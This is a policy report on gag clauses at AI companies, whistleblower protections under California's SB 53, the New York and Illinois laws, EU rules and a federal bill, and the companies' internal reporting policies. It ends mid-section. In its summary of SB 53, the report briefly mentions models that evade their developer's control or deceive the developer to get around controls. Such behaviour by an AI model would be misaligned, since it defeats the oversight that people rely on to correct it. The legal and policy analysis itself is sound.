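Sam Altman apologised on 18 May 2024, the day after the first Vox report. He confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, promised that OpenAI would not use it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

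The documents make this account hard to accept in full. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed staff equity. Under those documents, departing employees lost their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. The company could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and choose who took part in tender offers. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

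Altman may have signed without knowing about the clause, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers prepare. But it would be odd for lawyers to add such an unusual clause without telling anyone senior, and OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked how it had got there. The company's delay in fixing the problem is harder to excuse. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI said it discovered the problem in February, earlier than Kwon's message implied, yet Lightcap's signature appears on exit papers dated 29 April with the same kind of terms. Whichever discovery date is right, OpenAI kept using the papers after its own staff had spotted the problem, and changed course only when the press found out.

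### The release letters

On 23 May 2024, within a week of the first story, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI would also stop enforcing non-disparagement clauses and clauses against recruiting its staff. It would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers for departing employees.

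OpenAI's release of former employees from their non-disparagement agreements may not have freed everyone. It excluded agreements that were "mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, and Mowshowitz suggested that Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, might have done so. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees but gave no number.

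The letters also differed. One recipient learned that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which is a statement about current plans. Another got an outright release from only the non-disparagement and recruitment clauses, so the duty to keep the agreement secret apparently remained. The original contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, which raised doubts about whether an email could change it.

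*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to work out who was still bound by a non-disparagement agreement. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed one, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. The post invited anyone else who was free to speak to say so, which would make silence from the rest stronger evidence that they were still bound. The idea came from "warrant canaries", notices saying that a company has received no secret government order, which the company can remove if it receives one.

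The secrecy clause makes the count of five out of 500 hard to interpret, even though it looks damning. One former employee explained in the comments that he had wanted to announce his release, but noticed that he was still forbidden to admit there had been anything to release him from. He wrote to OpenAI for permission and got it. Others may not have bothered to ask, or may not have wanted to discuss the matter publicly. The low count is therefore weak evidence of how many letters OpenAI sent.

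OpenAI has also been vague about tender offers. In July 2024, a group of senators asked whether it would give up the power to exclude critics from these offers. OpenAI repeated in its written reply that it would not cancel vested equity.

### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former staff of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, twelve days after the release letters. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff, including Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders. The other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

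The signatories asked companies to commit themselves to four things:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by blocking vested economic benefits.
- They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns about risk with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
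- They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request goes furthest, because it would sometimes let an employee break a confidentiality agreement. The signatories accepted that staff should use an adequate anonymous channel first once one existed, but wanted staff to remain free to go straight to the public until then.

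Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group accused companies of recklessness without offering many details. The complaint is fair, since readers had little to check. But people who believe their contracts forbid them to disclose details cannot easily use those details to support their accusations, and the letter was mainly a request for rules that would allow such disclosure.

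The companies met parts of the list, but none is known to have accepted the fourth request. OpenAI had already dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit papers and later published a policy for raising concerns. It had also set up a Safety and Security Committee, but according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*, it announced the committee a week before the letter, so this was not a reply. Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms that same month and said that it had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind's contracts became the subject of a separate dispute two years later.

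### The complaint to the SEC

The next challenge relied on the law protecting people who report to the SEC, which a private contract cannot override. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (July 2024) reported that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, followed by a seven-page letter to the SEC's chair.

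KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations. According to the firm, the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations. Staff also had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements themselves confidential even if they broke securities law, and give up the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract containing a non-disclosure agreement, make the company tell past and present staff about their rights, fine it for each improper agreement, and order it to correct its culture of secrecy.

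These are allegations by lawyers for one side. The SEC had responded to the complaint, but it was unclear whether an investigation had begun. The second allegation, about the consent requirement, is probably the most serious for AI safety, because a worried engineer would need permission from the company she wants to report. A clause against public criticism would still leave her free to call a regulator.

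Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024), both from Massachusetts, then raised the non-disparagement clauses in a letter to Altman. Senator Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, asked Altman on 1 August for the revised agreements and for details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how many times employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

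### Anthropic's concealed agreements

While OpenAI was receiving most of the criticism, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had done something similar. He said he was confident, based on private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to disparage the company or mention the promise. He was not aware of any threat to vested equity.

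Neel Nanda confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had worked at Anthropic for six months, left in mid-2022 and signed a concealed non-disparagement agreement in return for cash. He was therefore bound by this agreement, and could not mention it, when he signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024, which asked companies to give up agreements of this kind.

Nanda's terms were much milder than OpenAI's. Anthropic offered him new money and paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes. The non-disparagement clause bound both sides and made exceptions for disclosures protected by British employment law and for reports to the police or regulators. In hindsight, Nanda still thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. He asked Anthropic to release him from the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses, and it did. His criticisms were moderate. He worried about Anthropic pushing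 the frontier forward, but he broadly admired the company and had recommended its safety jobs to friends.

An Anthropic co-founder replied publicly in July 2024 that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He conceded that this conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic had been removing the terms since 1 June, would let anyone who had signed them say so, and would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. The company would still honour its own obligations, such as those under mutual agreements.

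The co-founder also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this false, and the text that Nanda published supports him, at least for that agreement, which clearly required both parties to keep its "terms and existence" confidential. Anthropic gave up the practice more readily than OpenAI had, though both companies did so after outsiders had started asking about such agreements.

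### Meta takes a former employee to arbitration

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would not use these clauses against critics, but Meta used one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir about her time there. Meta began private arbitration, arguing that she had broken the non-disparagement promise in her 2017 severance agreement. An emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and repeating disparaging remarks about the company. He did not have to decide whether the book was true. Her publisher, which had not signed the agreement, continued to sell the book. Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate subcommittee in April.

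She worked in policy, so the case isn't direct evidence of what Meta's AI researchers have signed. But it shows that a large technology company will enforce such a promise more than seven years after someone leaves, and can get an order within days.

### What still binds staff in 2026

Google DeepMind has the best-documented restriction still in force. Its contracts forbid staff to criticise the company even after they leave, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which retells a Washington Post investigation from November 2026. Most of the London staff accepted the clause when they joined, so it covers people who have never been offered an exit deal. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026) reported that dozens of them discussed it in an internal group and that some compared it to Orwell's *1984*.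 They petitioned managers to remove the clause.

Google replied that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It has not changed old contracts. In new contracts, Google said, the clause no longer applies after employment ends, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026). New staff may therefore still be unable to criticise the company while they work there.

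It is not clear that a court would uphold the old clause. One employee concluded that if Google could not enforce it, the purpose was "to basically intimidate people". Inertia is another possible explanation, but Google would lose very little by amending the old contracts if it really does not intend to use the clause.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, objected to Google's cloud-computing contract with Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits her with helping to force Google's change of course. The first Right to Warn request covers only criticism about risks from AI, so a company could grant it in full and still silence an employee with the same complaint.

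DeepMind reportedly uses two other kinds of restriction. The first is the non-compete clause, which bars someone from working for a rival for a set time after leaving. Such clauses are generally void in California, but British courts will enforce reasonable ones. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding some staff in Britain to non-competes of up to a year, on full pay. A researcher who wants to resign over safety and continue the same work elsewhere may therefore have to spend up to a year out of a fast-moving field. The second is a limit on publication, which is the most common way for scientists to tell outsiders what a model can do. The Financial Times reported the same month that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and had made approval harder to get.

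OpenAI has not published a list of the mutual agreements it kept, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how many of its agreements remain. Much less is known about xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, whose standard contracts are not public. Benjamin De Kraker, an xAI engineer, said in February 2025 that he had resigned after the company told him to delete a post ranking its forthcoming Grok 3 model or lose his job. If his account is right, xAI interprets its confidentiality rules strictly, but his account doesn't show what people sign when they leave.

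Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain in place across the industry, and none of the changes since 2024 removed them.

### What a leaked contract can prove

A leaked contract is very good evidence of its own terms. Readers of the OpenAI papers could see the exact wording, the deadline and the signatures, and OpenAI apologised for the papers and never called them forgeries. But there were several versions of the contract, so not everyone who left signed the same terms. For example, people who left before OpenAI began granting equity in 2019 signed a release with no threat to equity.

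The contracts are much weaker evidence of how many people kept quiet because of them. A contract doesn't establish that anyone signed it, had a criticism worth making, wanted to make it in public, and held back because of this clause rather than for some other reason, and all four would have to be true.

Beth Barnes of METR, who signed the OpenAI release, discussed its effect on her in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. She had assumed that the non-disparagement clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and did not recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She said signing had probably influenced her somewhat, because she wanted companies to see her as someone who keeps agreements. But she thought other things held researchers back more. Confidentiality agreements already ruled out criticism based on what people had seen inside the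 companies. Companies could also retaliate informally, for instance by being less willing to collaborate or by making life harder for a critic's colleagues. And many researchers preferred to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

Barnes is one person, and people who were more frightened by the clause may be less willing to write about it. But the Right to Warn letter is consistent with Barnes's account. Its signatories wrote after OpenAI had begun releasing people from non-disparagement, and the obstacle they complained about was "broad confidentiality agreements". Removing non-disparagement clauses was worth doing, but it probably gave people less new freedom to speak than the publicity suggested.

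Grassley's question about requests to contact federal authorities could have produced one of the few firm figures on this subject. But even a complete answer would not have counted anyone who read the consent requirement and decided not to ask for permission.

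## What the law requires companies to publish and whom it protects

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from warning the authorities about a catastrophic danger. It also requires companies to publish much of what they used to publish voluntarily. New York and Illinois have passed similar acts that take effect in January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. A bill on AI whistleblowers has been before Congress since 2025.

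### What SB 53 makes companies publish

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages risks from models it uses internally. The act lets the company choose the thresholds, so a weak framework can be lawful if it covers every topic and the company follows it. A company can also weaken its framework later, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

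Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card with this information is enough. The duty applies only when a company makes a model available to a third party, so a model used only internally needs no public report. For internal models, the confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

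Companies may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes, but it covers stolen or altered weights and loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it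 and materially raises catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's servers and injured nobody, the incident might therefore not count unless the agent had also deceived its developer in this way.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only large developers are liable for them.

### Whom SB 53 protects

The act's whistleblower rules are separate, in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. They protect a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An employee who tests whether models can help with biological weapons clearly qualifies, but one who builds the billing system does not. A researcher who trains the model may not qualify either, although she may understand it better than the testers do. The text does not mention former employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created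 Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility in this way.

A covered employee can report either a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause for her belief, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and sensible mistake.

The catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

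- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some serious dangers. If a chatbot drove hundreds of users to harm themselves, one at a time, the harms would not count as a single incident. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, gives the example of a model that offers excellent guidance on conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. LawAI was criticising an early draft of SB 53, but the enacted list still does not cover this case.

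The act protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The list omits journalists, outside evaluators and, oddly, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports.

Large developers must also run the anonymous internal channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, a lower standard than the reasonable cause required for an outside report. The company must send her monthly updates, so the channel needs a way to reply to someone whose name the company doesn't know. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that an officer or director accused in a report is not shown that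 report or the response to it. This gives staff a route to the board, which the Right to Warn signatories asked for in 2024, but not the independent expert organisation they also wanted.

If the company retaliates, for example by dismissing her, the employee can sue. She has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees most when the retaliation is subtle. A court can also order temporary relief before the case ends, taking into account how the dismissal might frighten her colleagues, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

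The state's $1 million penalties do not apply to retaliation, so enforcing the ban on it depends largely on employees who are willing to sue. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about reports from covered employees. That should give the first official indication of whether anyone uses the law.

### The older laws underneath

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry and job. It forbids employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected breach of a law or regulation to a government agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the breach. It does not protect reports of dangers that don't break a law or regulation.

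SB 53 made this older section much more useful at AI companies. A large developer that ignores its own published framework now breaks a state statute, so any of its employees in California can report that with protection. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, gives breaches of a company's published safety policy and misleading statements about catastrophic risk as examples of reportable violations. Before 2026, an engineer outside the safety team who reported a broken safety promise would have had to find some other law the company had violated to be protected. A specific framework therefore protects staff better than a vague one, because they can point to the sentence the company broke.

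Federal securities law adds protection when the problem involves investors. SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied the rule to both private and listed companies. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts relied on this kind of protection.

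The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay to employees who suffer retaliation for reporting suspected securities violations, but only if they reported to the SEC. The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed this limit in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, lost his job after telling senior managers about suspected violations. Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had never gone to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 does protect internal reports, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities, and the employee generally has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

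Most people report concerns to their employer first, as companies say they should, so the decision denies them the stronger remedy. An engineer at a private AI company who suspects that it is misleading investors about safety has good reason to write to the SEC before telling her manager. A stock market listing would bring Anthropic's staff under Sarbanes-Oxley, and the company's prospectus has already given investors many statements about safety. But a danger that the company describes honestly would still not be a securities violation.

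Trade secret law is another obstacle. According to LawAI, a federal statute has since 2016 given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only when they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 protects a covered employee from retaliation when she reports a danger that breaks no law, but it doesn't give her immunity from trade secret claims. She could argue that a lawsuit over the report was retaliation, but she would be wise to see a lawyer before attaching any documents.

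### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than SB 53. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed a yearly audit, a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the whole section on whistleblowers, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two laws by the law firm Cooley. The whistleblower section had covered contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers as well as employees, and the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) has no replacement for it.

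Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires a yearly audit and includes a whistleblower section, but it does not include the ban on risky releases. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The table's deadlines and penalties for Illinois come from the version of the bill that the state Senate passed.

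| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Own whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
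| State's general law protects reports of lawful dangers | No | Yes | Yes |

New York's general whistleblower law, in the last row of the table, partly makes up for the state's deletion. The text published by the New York State Senate protects an employee who tells a supervisor or public body about a practice that she reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", or who refuses to take part in it. The law applies whatever her job duties are and has no threshold of 50 deaths. Before going to a public body, she must normally have made a good-faith effort to warn her employer. An engineer in a company's New York office who does not work on safety may well have more protection than a colleague in the same job in San Francisco.

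The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of the whistleblower section of California's SB 53, including its narrow definition of a covered employee, and also protects reports to Illinois's emergency management agency. But the Senate's version omitted California's rules on proof and temporary relief, and barred private lawsuits under the act. An employee who suffered retaliation would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which, according to LawAI, also covers good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers.

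The Illinois audits will check whether a company has complied with the act and its own framework. The auditor gets unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Such an audit could catch a company that skipped a promised test, but it would not establish that the test was any good.

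### The European rules

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined and must show compliance another way. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the European AI Office, which supervises these models. They have to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore learn less under the European rules than under California's, even though the regulator receives more information.

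The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm, and most are shorter than California's usual 15 days. Kodama and Chen list two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Some incidents that SB 53 leaves out because nobody was hurt would count under the Code.

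The EU's Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that member states have written into national law, protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act from August 2026. The Directive is broader than SB 53 in several respects. It covers contractors, job applicants and former workers, and its protections cannot be waived by contract. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for a justified reason.

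The law still requires a breach, or reasonable grounds to suspect one. The Code partly covers dangers that break no law. In Measure 8.3, signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives "competent authorities" information about systemic risks from their models that the person has reasonable grounds to believe. They also promise to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. However, companies make these commitments to the regulator, and a worker may not be able to enforce them in court.

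Anyone can send the AI Office a report through its online tool. According to Kodama and Chen, however, the Directive protects only employees whose contracts are governed by EU law, which excludes most staff in San Francisco even when Europeans use their models. It does not cover DeepMind's London staff either, but British law protects workers who disclose a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, with stricter conditions for disclosures to the press. British law also voids contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure.

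### An engineer who thinks a lawful release is dangerous

Suppose an engineer finds that a new model, with a little prompting, gives very effective help with making a biological weapon. Her company has followed its framework, described the test result honestly, and decided that its safeguards are good enough for release. She disagrees and thinks many people could die. As far as she knows, nobody has broken a law.

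If she works in California and her job is to assess such risks, SB 53 protects her when she tells her manager, because the danger involves a biological weapon and could kill more than 50 people, and her manager has authority over her. It also protects her if she tells the Attorney General, whether or not her manager agrees with her. If she works on another team and came across the result by chance, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects her, because she is not a covered employee under SB 53 and has no violation to report under section 1102.5. If she were fired, she could claim that the firing violated public policy, under a doctrine developed by judges, but LawAI warns that employees can rarely predict whether such a claim will succeed.

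An outside evaluator is not a protected recipient for either of them, even one who works in the company's offices with access like an employee's. The company can allow staff to speak freely to evaluators, but then she depends on how it later interprets that permission. A journalist is not a protected recipient either. If she gives a journalist the test results, the company can dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

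If she works in Paris, her protection depends on whether the release really is lawful. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that releases a model with inadequate safeguards may be breaking it. If the engineer has reasonable grounds to suspect this, the Directive protects her, whatever her job, when she reports it through the company's internal channel or directly to a competent authority such as the AI Office. It is less certain that the Directive covers a casual word with her manager, so the official channel is safer. The California Attorney General is not a competent authority under the Directive. If she accepts that the company has complied and simply disagrees with the law, her only protection is the Code's promise, which covers only reports to the authorities.

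In Paris, telling an outside evaluator would not normally count as a protected report unless the company had hired that evaluator to run its internal channel. Telling a journalist can count. The Directive protects public disclosure when the authorities have failed to act in time, usually within three months, or when the worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public. It also protects her if reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or have little prospect of success. A release planned for the following week might count as an imminent danger, but she would be risking her career on a court agreeing with her.

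### Congress and the attempts to override state law

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect the engineer more clearly. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and its six sponsors, including him, are three Republicans and three Democrats (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's own boss among the people she could tell. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, she could seek reinstatement and double back pay by complaining to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. No contract could waive these rights.

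The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee and had not moved by June 2026, although 22 groups had written in support of it (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office). That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, extending it to cover contractors. In August, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch wrote in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that they thought the amendment was the bill's best chance of a vote. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to introduce it again.

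The federal government has put more effort into restricting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the attempts from a December 2025 executive order, which set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, to a July 2026 proposal in which the Federal Trade Commission argued that federal rules implicitly displace some of those laws. None of these attempts is a statute, and SB 53 remains in force.

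Congress could override state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI endorsed independent audits under the plan in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In November, Trahan called for the bill to set minimum requirements instead, so that stricter state laws would survive.

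The three areas don't include whistleblower protection, so California's rules on retaliation would probably remain in force if the bill passed as written. But if Congress removed the state's publishing duties, staff could no longer report breaches of them. Section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law, so how much protection staff lost would depend on how demanding the federal duties were.

### How far protection should go

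The main argument for wider protection is that many of the worst AI risks are still legal. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body beforehand. They also point out that the "substantial and specific danger" standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. They somewhat overstate the gap between the states when they describe New York's law as the only one that covers more than legal violations, since Illinois has a similar standard.

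LawAI adds that uncertainty itself keeps people quiet. An employee deciding whether to risk her job can't easily tell whether her duties make her "responsible" for addressing critical incidents, or whether an accident would kill 40 people or 60. Under a plain rule covering all staff, she wouldn't have to answer either question.

False reports are a reasonable worry. Predictions about AI risk are uncertain, and capable researchers disagree about them. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could also file a report to make the dismissal harder, and California's burden of proof would make this tactic more effective. Requiring reasonable cause and a specific danger excludes the weakest claims, though a court would sometimes have to decide whether a technical fear was reasonable. Confidential reporting to an official also limits the damage from an honest mistake, because the official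 can investigate the report and drop it. For this to work, the state needs people who can tell a good report from a bad one.

Leaks are a bigger danger. LawAI argues that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company steal a rival's weights or algorithms by hiring one employee who had access to them. Such a law could also protect someone who published details of a dangerous capability that others could then copy. LawAI suggests designating a government office that can handle sensitive reports securely. SB 53 already exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports on.

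The risk of leaks is a strong reason to limit who can receive a protected report, but a poor reason to limit who can make one. An engineer outside the safety team who writes confidentially to the Attorney General reveals no more than a safety tester who does the same. California could extend SB 53's protections to all staff and contractors, and replace the threshold of 50 deaths with New York's standard, without protecting disclosures to the press. It is harder to decide whether to protect reports to outside evaluators. They can understand a technical warning better than most officials, and some already work under confidentiality agreements, but they have no public duty to act on what they hear and often depend on the company for access.

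## The companies' written rules for raising concerns

Employees usually raise concerns inside their company first, where its rules determine who reads the report and what happens next. Two frontier developers have published such rules. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy took its current 13-page form on 12 January 2026, replacing a three-page version from October 2024. Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Anthropic's log of changes to the RSP shows that the revised text was posted on 24 March and lists no newer version of the reporting policy up to late May. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, however, adds promises about how the company handles reports.

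### What staff can report

OpenAI (2026) divides concerns into two kinds. "Misconduct" means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, and includes fraud, harassment and security breaches. An "AI Safety Concern" is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, for instance because safeguards are weak or testing has gaps. It need not involve a broken rule, so an engineer who thinks a lawful release is dangerous can use the policy whatever her job is, while SB 53 protects her only if she works on such risks.

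OpenAI investigates misconduct but only reviews AI Safety Concerns. The policy specifies that this review is not a formal investigation, because the aim is to help the company make good decisions. One argument for this approach is that many disagreements about safety are matters of judgement, and a researcher who thinks a safeguard is too weak may not want to start an inquiry into her colleagues.

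OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but counts an "intentional" violation of a safety policy as misconduct. It usually takes an investigation to find out whether a breach was intentional, so OpenAI may have to guess at intent before deciding whether to investigate.

Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Separate, unpublished policies deal with fraud, harassment and other breaches of the law. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic described some of its wider rules, including whom they cover and how they protect people who report externally, but prospective employees cannot read the rules themselves. An engineer who thinks the RSP is too weak has no breach to report, but she could use a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Anthropic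 lists this forum among its internal channels, along with an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services.

Anthropic's published reporting procedure covers breaches of the RSP, which the company calls voluntary, but not breaches of the Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document it uses to meet its duties under SB 53. Yet state law probably protects an employee who reports a breach of the framework, and her legal claim is weaker if the breach concerns only the RSP.

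### Who can report, and who will know

OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, which is broader than SB 53, which excludes contractors. OpenAI asks contractors to go to their own employer first unless there is an emergency or the concern involves OpenAI employees. The policy mentions former employees only in an appendix on the European Union.

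Anthropic wrote its whistleblowing policy for employees and board members. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) suggested that the December text might also cover research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models, and wanted Anthropic to clarify this. The answer matters for embedded assessors, who may see a breach before most staff do.

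OpenAI and Anthropic both accept anonymous reports. OpenAI's Integrity Line has taken them since April 2024, and OpenAI says the company has no access to technical data that could identify the sender. Its Compliance team can send questions back through the line without learning who the sender is. Anthropic uses a reporting tool sold by NAVEX.

These tools make a message harder to trace, but a manager can still guess who sent it, especially if only a few people knew about the problem. OpenAI's European appendix partly deals with this by forbidding staff to pass on information that would let others deduce who raised the concern, unless that person consents or the law requires it. Elsewhere, OpenAI promises only to limit information to people who need to know it.

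### Who handles a report

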